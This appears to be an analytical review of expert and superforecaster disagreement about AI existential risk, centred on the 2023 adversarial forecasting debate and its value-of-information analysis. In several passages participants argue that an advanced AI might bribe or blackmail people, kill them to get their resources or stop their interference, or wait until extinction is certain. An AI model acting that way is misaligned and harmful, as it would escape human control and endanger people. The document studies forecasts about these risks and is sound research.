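We can judge that number by comparing it with the most information any question could give this person. The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. They think there is a 25 percent chance of learning that it will, which would give them log(1/0.25) = 0.602, and a 75 percent chance of learning that it won't, which would give them log(1/0.75) = 0.125. The weighted average is 0.244, so the question in the example gives them about 5 percent of the maximum.

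The score is only 5 percent because the answer that might cut someone's estimate by three-quarters comes up just one time in five. By comparison, a question with equal chances of doubling the person's estimate to 50 percent or cutting it to zero would score only 38 percent. A question that scores 5 percent is therefore a respectable crux, although it leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

At the other extreme, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the page with the debate's data and code, gives the example of a skeptic called Eve. She put the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent and would not have changed that estimate after a certain kind of severe AI-assisted cyberattack. The question of whether such an attack would happen therefore had a VOI of zero for her, however likely the attack was.

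Skeptics' scores are low partly for mathematical reasons. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1 percent is nearly certain it won't happen, so even learning the outcome for certain would be worth only 0.0034 to them, about a seventieth of what it would be worth to someone at 25 percent. To be consistent, they also can't expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising their estimate to 1 percent or higher, since that alone would put their current estimate above 0.1 percent. To make the sides easier to compare, Rosenberg and colleagues also give each score as a percentage of the person's maximum possible score.

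### Questions that mattered and questions that didn't

The table gives median answers for seven of the events, all with a deadline in 2030. "Estimate" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 if the event happens, and "information" means the share of the maximum VOI. Numbers in the same row may come from different people.

| Event | Concerned: chance | Concerned: estimate | Concerned: information | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: estimate | Skeptics: information |
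|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds certain dangerous capabilities in leading AI models | 25% | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 1% | 0.90% |
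| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 0.43% | 5% | 1% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0.10% | 0% |

At least half of each side would not have changed their estimate if US economic growth had reached 4 percent. Many saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and others pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Much faster growth mattered a good deal to the concerned side. For its median member, the question of whether world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070 scored 8.93 percent of the maximum, more than any question about events before 2030.

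The answers to five other questions would not change what the median member of either side thought about catastrophe. The two sides disagreed widely on one of these, whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before release in the next few years. The median concerned participant thought this 80 percent likely and the median skeptic 10 percent. The two sides agreed on some other questions. Both thought it likely that AI would write long programs without bugs by 2030 (65 percent for the concerned side and 70 percent for the skeptics). The skeptics thought AI more likely to solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems than the concerned side did, at 20 percent against 10.

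A question can also score zero because it is poorly designed. Both sides thought instrumental convergence was important, but a question about whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of it in AI models scored zero. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. Another thought the answer depended entirely on who was judging, so the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

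Rosenberg and colleagues find no overlap between the five best near-term questions for each side, apart from the questions about peers. The concerned side's list is mostly about alignment. The skeptics' list includes lethal technologies, AI interference in an election, and developers shutting down a system that had sought power. If the sides are uncertain about such different things, researchers could spend years answering one side's questions without persuading the other.

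But the overlap depends partly on how we rank the questions. Rosenberg and colleagues rank them by median VOI. If we rank them by share of the maximum instead, the question about dangerous capabilities comes second for the skeptics and is also in the concerned side's top five. So at least one event seemed informative to both sides.

The rankings are also uncertain because each side had only eleven people. Rosenberg and colleagues drew new samples at random from the participants to see how much the order changed. The concerned side's best questions stayed near the top. The skeptics' best question beat each of its rivals in only about three-quarters of the samples, and the order of their weaker questions was mostly due to chance.

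The quick forecasts were not very stable either. Given ten minutes, the median skeptic saw a 15 percent chance that the United States would be carrying out at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030. Given an hour, the median skeptic saw a 50 percent chance that it would adopt at least five of those twelve. The second probability should have been lower, because adopting five policies is harder than adopting four.

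Each person's own best question scored higher than the group's best question. It was worth 5.29 percent of the maximum to the median concerned participant and 9.53 percent to the median skeptic, eight times as much as the best question for the skeptics as a group. This suggests that skeptics had cruxes, but that these differed from person to person. The individual figures are probably too high, because the highest of more than thirty rough scores tends to be high partly by chance.

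Better questions may exist. In a separate project already under way during the debate, McCaslin and colleagues used VOI to compare questions drawn from expert interviews with popular AI questions on forecasting sites. For the eight superforecasters who judged them, the average question from the interviews was about nine times as informative.

### The event most likely to narrow the gap

A question can matter a great deal to two people without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination (VOD) is their disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. To measure disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues add up what each person would gain in log score by switching to the other's estimate, if the other were right. For two estimates a and b, this simplifies to:

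Disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate VOD with two imaginary people. Alice is 99 percent sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of disaster at 60 percent. Bob puts both at 1 percent. Their disagreement is 0.59 × log(148.5), or about 1.28. If AGI arrives, Bob will also say 60 percent, and the disagreement will fall to zero. If it doesn't, Bob will say 0.4 percent while Alice will still say 60 percent, and the disagreement will grow to about 1.53. Because Alice and Bob disagree about how likely AGI is, the calculation uses a compromise between their odds, which is 50 percent here. The expected disagreement is then about 0.77, so learning whether AGI arrives should reduce their disagreement by about 40 percent.

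No question in the debate came close to settling the disagreement. The best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find certain of those capabilities by the end of 2030. Pairing each of the eleven skeptics with each of the eleven concerned participants gives 121 pairs. This was the best near-term question for 49 of them, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

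For the pair in the middle of the ranking, Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the numbers were:

| | Now | If the evaluator finds the capabilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe according to Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Chance of catastrophe according to Blake | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Yael put the chance that an evaluator would find the capabilities at 31.5 percent and Blake put it at 15 percent, which gives a compromise of about 22 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap should shrink by 5.35 percent, to 21.48 points, but they seem to have taken that percentage from the logarithmic measure and applied it to the gap in points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points. By either method, the best shared crux would remove only about one point from a gap of nearly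 23.

Discovering the capabilities would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. The gap would narrow only if the evaluators found nothing. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but saw only a 1 percent chance that the evaluators would find the capabilities.

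Yael doesn't expect the gap to narrow. If we use Yael's own 31.5 percent instead of the compromise, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. People whose forecasts are consistent never expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average. The expected gap shrinks because the compromise gives bad news a lower probability than Yael does, which makes Yael more likely to end up reassured. A question can therefore bring two people closer when the skeptic thinks bad news is less likely than the worried person does, and can drive them apart when the skeptic thinks it is more likely.

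The question about alignment researchers halving their estimates was the worst for agreement. A concerned participant called Riley, who put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent, thought there was a 20 percent chance that the researchers would do this. Riley's estimate would fall to 15 percent if they did and rise to about 34 percent if they didn't. A skeptic called Claire thought the halving only 1 percent likely, and it wouldn't have changed Claire's estimate. A compromise between their two forecasts of the halving makes the rise in Riley's estimate more likely than Riley thought, so the expected disagreement between the two grows by about 10 percent.

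Participants also interpreted the dangerous-capabilities question differently. A positive finding would have made some concerned participants less worried, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous systems in time. Others would have taken it as a sign that dangerous AI was closer than they had thought. James, a skeptic, pointed out that a system might have the capabilities "only barely". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the debate noted that one version of the criteria would be much harder to meet than the others. Worried forecasters may therefore have been predicting an alarming discovery while skeptics were predicting a technicality.

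The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that no single question is likely to remove much of a large disagreement, because people would already disagree less if one could. Alice and Bob are a counterexample. They disagree a lot about disaster mainly because they disagree about AGI, so one answer could settle much of their dispute. The debate's participants could likewise have disagreed about 2100 mainly because they disagreed about 2030, but this wasn't the case for the questions they tried. However, they considered each event alone, and nobody asked how their estimates would change if several surprising things happened together.

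### Why each side would listen to its own peers

Each side's best question with a 2030 deadline was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned side's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimated probability of existential catastrophe had halved. The skeptics' question was whether the median XPT superforecaster's estimated probability of extinction from AI would rise from 0.38 percent to at least 5 percent. The concerned side's question had no value to the median skeptic, and the skeptics' question had only 0.43 percent of the maximum value to the median concerned participant.

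One explanation is that people defer to their group. One skeptic did defer to other people, doubling their forecast because most people's were higher and citing the "Wisdom of the crowds". Riley's answer also fits, since Riley would have halved their estimate if the alignment researchers had halved theirs.

The other explanation is that people expect their peers to respond sensibly to evidence. If researchers you trust become much less worried by 2030, they have probably learned something that would reassure you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation more likely, and the median answers give it some support. If the superforecasters reached 5 percent, the median skeptic would go only to 1 percent, whereas someone who copied the group would go to 5. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would go from 25 to 6 percent, a fall of more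 than half. But these answers can't rule out a mixture of trust and conformity. The organisers could have separated the two by asking participants how they would respond if their peers changed their minds for reasons the participants had read and found weak.

Gus, a skeptic, saw no reason to follow the alignment researchers if they changed their minds, because they thought very differently from Gus and had not been convincing so far. Gus added, "It would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind". That is sensible, but Gus could have said the same about superforecasters.

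The scores exaggerate how much less the skeptics trusted the other side, because one question was about superforecasters becoming more worried and the other was about alignment researchers becoming less worried. A skeptic at 0.1 percent has plenty of room to raise their estimate but almost none to lower it. Even a skeptic who thought there was a 3 percent chance of the alignment researchers becoming less worried, and would have halved their own estimate in response, would have got only about 0.06 percent of the maximum score from that question. Still, seven of the nine skeptics who answered it said they would not change their estimate at all. It would have been fairer to ask both sides about each group becoming more worried and about each group becoming less worried.

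Whichever explanation is right, listening mainly to peers can keep a group from questioning an assumption its members share. If the five alignment researchers share a premise with the concerned participants, it will affect how they interpret whatever happens by 2030. Someone who waits for them to change their minds is relying on people who are unlikely to question that premise, and a skeptic who waits for other superforecasters has the same problem.

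## The assumptions the debate brought out

The two sides of the 2023 debate agreed that powerful AI will probably be developed by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The median skeptic put the probability at 90 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 percent.

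If only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, dividing each side's final estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives the risk once powerful AI exists:

- Skeptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 = 0.13%
- Concerned participants: 20% ÷ 0.88 = 22.7%

The concerned side's estimate is 167 times the skeptics' before the division and 170 times after it, so almost all of the disagreement is about what happens once powerful AI exists.

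The calculation is approximate because medians don't combine exactly. The 90 and 88 percent figures come from a survey in which participants divided 100 percent among eleven possible outcomes by 2100. Each person's answers should have added up to 100, but the skeptics' medians add up to only 78. Someone could also cause a catastrophe with a weaker AI. Still, the difference between 90 and 88 percent is too small to explain much of a gap this large.

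The table gives the medians for ten of the outcomes. Well-being is the average score, from 0 to 10, that people in the median country give their own lives. "Low" means below 4, "middling" means 4 to 8, and "high" means above 8. Bolivia, the median country for 2020 to 2022, scored 5.7.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
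| Powerful AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population by more than half | 5% | 1% |
| Low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Low well-being, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, middling well-being | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, high well-being | 38% | 13.5% |
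| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The concerned participants gave more weight than the skeptics to both good and bad outcomes. They thought a very happy world was nearly three times as likely as the skeptics did, while the skeptics gave more weight to worlds not too different from today's. One assumption behind the concerned participants' forecasts therefore seems to be that powerful AI will change almost everything, for better or worse.

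The skeptics also saw a fair chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely used, because of its cost or a collective decision to hold it back. If we leave out those scenarios too, the concerned side's estimate is still about 140 times the skeptics'.

### When AI becomes the dominant force

Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To meet this condition, AI would need at least as much power over people as people had over other animals and plants in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned side and 2450 for the skeptics. Three of the eleven skeptics said it would never happen.

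The typical skeptic expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but people to stay in charge for centuries afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues held follow-up calls with three skeptics to find out why. One argument was that the last few percent of tasks could take very long to automate, as with self-driving cars. Another was that AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources, and these would lag behind its intellectual ones. Skeptics also pointed to how slowly people adopt new technology even when it works. The concerned side replied that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, and that AI could speed up its own development.

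Kim, a skeptic, doubted that such a feedback loop would lead to explosive growth. Books help people make more books, and trucks carry truck parts, but neither led to explosive growth. Kim also argued that AI research isn't held back by a shortage of talented people. The leading companies employed a few hundred very able people and could hire from millions more around the world if it were worth the cost. AI systems that did research at the same cost as humans might therefore change little.

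Xander, on the concerned side, replied that the number of people inventing things has been the main limit on economic growth. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which produced the resources to support even more people. That loop weakened in the 1960s, when population growth stopped following economic growth. Digital workers could restart the loop and make it run much faster, because a company can build a data centre in far less than the roughly 20 years it takes to raise a person.

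This exchange is one of the most promising in the debate because Kim accepted that things would be different if AI researchers became more cost-effective than human ones, and companies can measure whether that has happened.

The forecasts of economic growth also show how much the two sides disagreed about the speed of change. The median concerned participant put the chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070 at 43 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 2 percent. The skeptics' highest estimate of that chance, 11.2 percent, was below the concerned participants' lowest, 15 percent.

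People on the same side disagreed about what rapid economic growth from AI would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Vincent, a concerned participant, put the risk at 60 percent if such growth happened and about 14 percent if it didn't, because AI that could transform the economy would probably also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella, also concerned, put it at 1 percent with such growth and about 20 percent without it. The question excluded growth produced by AI outside human control, so Stella took rapid growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable systems.

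The displacement dates are harder to interpret than the growth forecasts. Ryan, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the debate, asked whether AI would count as the dominant force if people followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or gradually merged with machines. The institute replied that the forecasting question allowed for the helpful advisers but was ambiguous about merging. Some skeptics expected people and AI to merge, so part of the 405-year gap could be a disagreement about what counts as displacement.

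### What an advanced AI would want

Both sides thought an AI could have goals that would lead it to kill people, but they disagreed about how likely this was. Before rounding, the concerned side's median for intentional extinction by AI was 800 times the skeptics', compared with 18 times for extinction caused by people using AI. The skeptics expected the harm from AI to come mostly from its users, and they were more worried than the concerned side about people using AI to make life miserable.

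Skeptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Gus thought that even a superintelligent AI with a will of its own would have only about a 15 percent chance of seeking human extinction. Others pointed out that violence and deception have downsides, so a clever system might avoid them. Systems trained on human writing might also absorb human values. Blake found it odd to imagine a mind that understood the world superbly but used that understanding only to gather resources for some narrow purpose.

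Concerned participants answered that an AI wouldn't need to want people dead. It might kill them to get their land and energy or to stop them from interfering, or its huge construction projects might kill them as a side effect. Stella argued that training on human data offers limited protection. A person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal, so a system could learn to imitate people without sharing what makes them behave as they do. It might then act very differently in situations unlike its training.

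The two sides were partly counting different things. The skeptics asked how many goals involve getting rid of people, while the concerned participants asked how many would be easier to achieve with people out of the way. The answer could be "very few" to the first question and "most" to the second. Neither answer is enough to determine how likely a trained system is to act on such a goal, because developers don't choose goals at random from a list. Experiments on AI systems can provide evidence about that likelihood, and the skeptics said they would take it seriously.

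### Killing everyone, and preventing it

The skeptics gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the concerned side gave a 32 percent chance. The two sides' odds differ by a factor of 47, compared with 208 for their final estimates of existential catastrophe. Disagreement about how hard it would be to kill the last survivors could therefore explain a four- or fivefold difference in the odds, more than it seemed to explain in the XPT. It would not explain the remaining 47-fold difference, which concerns a disaster that could leave three billion people alive.

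Skeptics had detailed reasons for thinking some people would survive. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, the capital of the Canadian territory of Nunavut, which people can reach only by air or sea. Ike noted that about three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's population live off the land in rural areas, so more than seven million people could survive in that country alone. Kim argued that the most powerful AI would have the least need to exterminate people, while a weaker AI would have more need but would probably fail.

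Concerned participants thought a superintelligent AI would overcome such obstacles. They didn't find it very reassuring that humans can't think of a way to do so, since the AI would be much cleverer. Pascal added that an AI able to kill most people could wait until it was sure of killing everyone.

Pascal also found a possible crux by asking Flint, a skeptic, whether it would matter if an AI could wipe out humanity with less than a thousandth of its resources. Flint said it would. Pascal then linked the share of resources needed to economic growth. If AI made the world economy grow by 15 percent a year for 30 years, output would be about 66 times as high, and Pascal thought wiping out humanity would probably still take more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. At 30 percent a year, output would be about 2,600 times as high, and Pascal thought it fairly likely that it would take less.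 The disagreement about extinction therefore depends partly on the disagreement about growth.

The risk also depends on how people respond to the danger. Skeptics expected developers to build safeguards and governments to step in. James, a skeptic, compared future AIs that hunt for misaligned ones to an immune system. Another argument, called the "warning paradox", was that loud warnings make disaster less likely because they prompt people to act. By this argument, high estimates from safety researchers can be a reason for a lower estimate.

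Concerned participants replied that the world had come close to nuclear war several times and had responded poorly to climate change. Riley pointed out that regulation usually comes years after the first problems appear. A company could also find it profitable to take a small risk of global disaster, because it would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger.

The skeptics were not counting on early regulation. They saw a 15 percent chance that the United States and China would belong to an international body for AI safety standards by 2030, compared with 25 percent for the concerned side. In their quick forecasts, they also thought required testing of AI was much less likely than the concerned side did. They seem confident that people will act once the danger is obvious. That is reasonable if AI becomes dangerous gradually and people survive its early failures, but it offers little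 protection if people can't recover from the first serious failure.

### Whether survival or disaster is the default

Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that both sides multiplied the probabilities of a list of events, but listed different events. Skeptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, which made extinction look unlikely. Teshi called this "default-success". Concerned participants listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive, which made survival look unlikely. Teshi called this "default-failure".

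Either list can sound plausible by itself, even when the two contradict each other. Suppose extinction requires five failures, each with a 30 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. Now suppose survival requires five successes, each with a 75 percent chance. The chance of survival is then 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, which leaves a 76 percent chance of extinction rather than 0.24 percent. Asking every participant to fill in both lists would have exposed this kind of inconsistency. Participants would then have had to decide which steps they had misjudged, or whether their lists left out other ways to die or survive.

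In a recorded call, Wesley, who was concerned, and Blake, who was skeptical, came close to identifying their defaults. Wesley compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator is stuck. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed yet, but the car keeps speeding up. Blake agreed that a crash was possible, but said predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1. Blake also thought the world was too complex to follow a tidy theory of how disaster would unfold.

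Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" If nobody can predict how things will turn out, it isn't clear why people should survive nearly all the surprises. Blake didn't know whether anyone would invent adequate safeguards in time, and guessed that they would be haphazard and partly effective. Wesley couldn't see how this was consistent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe.

Wesley's default needs defending too. Wesley argued that if we couldn't predict anything, we should expect humans to be gone, since almost any random rearrangement of the universe's atoms would contain no people. But the future starts with eight billion people who want to live and can respond to what happens, so it isn't a random rearrangement.

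Which claims people call extraordinary also depends on their defaults. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned side thought it was that humanity would go on surviving alongside something smarter than itself. Someone who considered only a record of 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, without extinction might put the risk for the next century at about one in 2,000, or 0.05 percent, which is close to the typical skeptic's estimate. But none of those centuries included machines smarter than people, so the record may be a poor guide to the next one.

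Wesley suggested a good way to find out what the disagreement was about: asking Blake whether humanity would survive if a far more intelligent alien species arrived on Earth, didn't care about people, and wanted an atmosphere without oxygen. If Blake still expected humanity to survive, the two disagreed about how resilient people are; otherwise, they disagreed about whether AI would resemble the aliens. Blake didn't rule out either possibility.

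### Past cases and theoretical arguments

Blake was also skeptical because earlier predictions of disaster hadn't come true, including the "population bomb", the panic over Halley's Comet, and the Y2K computer bug. Blake thought each relied on a reasonable-sounding argument that left out much of the world's complexity. Wesley thought past cases were less useful than usual for AI, and preferred to examine the arguments themselves.

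Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI, but the evidence for that is limited. Both sides used both reference classes and theoretical arguments. The concerned participants used the species that humans had driven to extinction as a reference class, and Kim's argument that powerful AIs would have little need to kill people was purely theoretical.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post proposed other explanations for the concerned participants' trust in long arguments. One suggested it might be special pleading, unless they trusted such arguments on other subjects too. Another thought it followed from the burden of proof. On this view, skeptics can point out that nobody has ever built an AGI or a fully automated supply chain, while people who expect a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, which requires long theoretical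 arguments. Someone replied that they accepted this explanation but that it didn't make the arguments any more reliable, since long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

Researchers can test these explanations. Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether the same people trust multi-step arguments in debates about other subjects, and whether people who trust them forecast better or worse. If the concerned participants trusted such arguments only on AI, calling this a difference in worldview would be misleading. If people who trusted them forecast badly on many subjects, the skeptics would have a strong case for discounting such arguments about AI.

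### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. The harms were the first six outcomes in the table: extinction by any of the three routes, the loss of more than half the population, and the two kinds of low well-being. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of them happening in the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 30 percent.

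| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6 percent, not 30, which is another example of medians failing to combine.

Much of the original gap therefore comes from the choice of deadline and outcome. James said he would have given a substantially different estimate if the question had been about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because people would have more time to build a superintelligent AI, and it would have more time to become misaligned and kill everyone. A skeptic like James accepts much of the case for AI risk and disagrees mainly about the date.

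But the sides may have agreed on the total while expecting different outcomes. Judging by the medians for the separate outcomes, low well-being accounted for most of the skeptics' 7.6 percent before 2100, and extinction accounted for less than 0.1 percentage points. For the concerned side, extinction made up about two-thirds of the total. Nobody asked about extinction alone over the thousand years, so we don't know whether the skeptics expected it later or mostly expected lesser harms.

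The skeptics' forecasts also imply that the risk falls after the 22nd century. They gave 12 percent for that century and 20 percent for the more than eight centuries after 2200, or about 2.4 percent per century. Both sides therefore expected the risk to peak and then fall, though the concerned side expected this much sooner.

The concerned side's figures fall from 35 percent before 2100 to 3 percent in the following century. They seem to think humanity will be fairly safe if it survives this century. Perhaps they expected people to have solved the problem for good by then, but none of the main arguments that Rosenberg and colleagues list for their side supports this. It is the debate's clearest example of a premise that greatly affected the concerned side's forecasts but received little attention.

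Definitions could also make the original gap look too small. Ryan thought the debate's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he would call existential catastrophes. He would also count cases where AIs seize power violently and kill billions of people but leave many others alive, or where they gain legal rights and slowly acquire most of the world's wealth peacefully. If other worried people agree with Ryan, they would put the chance of permanently losing control to AI above 20 percent. The skeptics might also give a higher estimate for that question, and the debate didn't measure whose estimate would rise more.

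### Which premises fit the definition

A community-specific assumption is held by only one group, whose members rarely argue for it among themselves. The debate alone can't show that only one group holds a premise, because the organisers chose participants for their views. Other surveys provide evidence about some of the premises. The judgements in this table are tentative.

| Premise | Specific to one community? | Argued for? | Possible test |
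|---|---|---|---|
| AI will transform the economy quickly | Partly: the XPT's AI experts thought it much likelier than superforecasters did, and conference authors are divided | Yes, by both sides | Cost of AI research, speed of adoption, growth |
| Advanced AI is likely to have dangerous goals | Probably not: half of Field's respondents expected drives for self-preservation and control | Yes, at length | Experiments on AI systems |
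| Killing everyone will stay very hard | Common among superforecasters, but concerned participants also knew the argument | Yes | Only partly, through estimates of the resources needed |
| People will respond in time | Unclear | Yes, mostly by example | Responses to early AI accidents |
| Survival, or disaster, is the default | Possibly, on both sides | Rarely, until someone asks | None directly, but people can check their own consistency |
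| Past cases deserve more trust than long arguments, or less | Unclear without evidence from other subjects | Partly | Accuracy of each method on questions with known answers |
| The danger mostly passes after this century | Possibly, among worried people | Hardly | None soon |

Each side's assumption about what happens by default is more likely to have gone unexamined than the premise of dangerous goals, which gets much of the attention in arguments about AI risk and which safety researchers have often defended. The concerned participants' summary of the skeptics' case included the assumption that success is the default, but the skeptics' summary of the concerned case left out the assumption that failure is the default. This is weak evidence that the skeptics were less aware that their own default was in dispute.

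### Two other diagnoses

Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of safety researchers, also wrote an essay on why machine learning researchers do so little about AI risk. He thinks few of them have firm reasons to expect a good outcome, and that they instead assume things will go well by default and nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence of danger. This is close to Teshi's default-success, but Bensinger adds four habits of mind that could sustain it.

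One habit is confusing cautious predictions with cautious decisions. In an example Bensinger takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone planning a toll bridge's finances should assume half as many cars as expected, while the engineer should assume ten times as many. A researcher who predicts that AI will have modest effects may feel careful, but it would be reckless to build AI on that assumption. Another habit is waiting for a clear alarm that may never come. People also assume that AGI will resemble familiar systems, and they treat extinction as distant and abstract, which they would never do with a threat to their own family.

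Bensinger's essay has a weakness, which is that he explains why researchers fail to act on an argument he already accepts, and he relies mostly on his impressions. His explanation doesn't fit the debate's skeptics very well, because they had studied the subject at length and could give reasons for their views. Blake even combined a low prediction with a cautious decision, saying that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. Most of these skeptics were superforecasters, though, so Bensinger could still be right about machine learning researchers, many of whom told AI Impacts that alignment was very important but not especially urgent.

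One reader of the essay suggested that machine learning researchers instead differ in how much they trust abstract arguments without direct evidence. On this view, a researcher who writes "10 percent" on a survey may have no settled opinion about extinction, because they have never treated it as a real possibility. This explanation resembles the debate's disagreement about theory and past cases, and it doesn't assume that the researchers are making a mistake. If it is right, the survey medians for machine learning researchers are a weaker measure of their beliefs than they appear to be.

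Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for premises without bringing opponents together. They used an algorithmic method to reconstruct the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast about existential risk, jobs and human relationships. They looked for the question each debate depended on, and concluded that people disagree mainly about causes, predictions, and what intelligence and control are, rather than about moral values.

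Truong and colleagues point out that the 2023 debate suggests the same thing. Their podcast analysis is useful support, because podcast guests can talk about values as much as they like, whereas the debate's organisers asked for forecasts and so were likely to find disagreements about forecasts. The method is also much cheaper than months of moderated discussion. But it covers only the reasons people express, which may not be the reasons they hold their views, and it doesn't assess whether the premises are sound. A premise that a whole community takes for granted may also never come up on a podcast. In the debate, Wesley could ask Blake why complexity should make survival more likely, although the call ended before Blake answered.

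## What changes when the sample or the wording changes

Before attributing a gap between groups to an unexamined assumption, we need to know how much the answers depend on who took part and how the organisers phrased the question. Several studies varied the sample or the wording, sometimes by accident.

### Who took part

In the XPT, 42 percent of experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. This difference could in principle account for the whole gap on AI. Suppose every expert who had been to a meetup gave a high estimate and the other 58 percent answered like superforecasters. The median expert would then match the superforecaster at the 86th percentile (50 ÷ 58), whose estimate could easily be eight times the superforecasters' median. However, the 42 percent covers experts on every subject, not just AI, and doesn't show how those who went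 to meetups answered. They may also have gone because they were already worried.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that personality may also affect the results. Superforecasters enter tournaments anyway, but an expert who agrees to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers may be unusually open to strange ideas. The reader proposed adding a third group of academics who work on unrelated subjects. If they also gave high estimates, knowledge of AI would be a less convincing explanation for the experts' answers.

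It would help to compare good forecasters from different circles. While the XPT was still running, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no catastrophe happened before AI was advanced enough to try. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction at 0.38 percent and of it causing a catastrophe at 2.13 percent. These are different questions, since a takeover needn't kill anyone, but Samotsvety's odds of a takeover were still 15 times the superforecasters' odds of a catastrophe.

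Effective altruism explains part of this difference. Six of the eleven Samotsvety forecasters had been highly engaged in the movement before they joined the group. The other five put the chance of a catastrophe at 14 percent, which is half the whole group's odds but more than seven times the superforecasters' odds. They were also slightly more confident than the whole group that transformative AI would arrive by 2100 (86 percent against 81). But their judgements aren't independent, because members discuss AI with one another and several became more involved in effective altruism after joining.

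Samotsvety's members are also skilled forecasters. Another reader of the institute's announcement noted that Scott Alexander had singled out the group for its results in a forecasting contest. So forecasting skill alone can't explain the superforecasters' low estimates. Skill on short-run questions seems compatible with estimates anywhere from a fraction of a percent to 25 percent.

The audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 gave much higher estimates still. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was the speaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the event's moderator, Greg Kestin, reports that 89 of about 180 attendees answered the same questions before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe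 disempowerment was already in the 40 to 60 percent range before Soares spoke.

The answer options may have pushed people's estimates up. Kestin and Soares labelled 20 to 40 percent "possible but unlikely" and anything under 5 percent "very unlikely or impossible". Someone who thought extinction was possible but unlikely therefore had a reason to pick a number at least fifty times the superforecasters' median. Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

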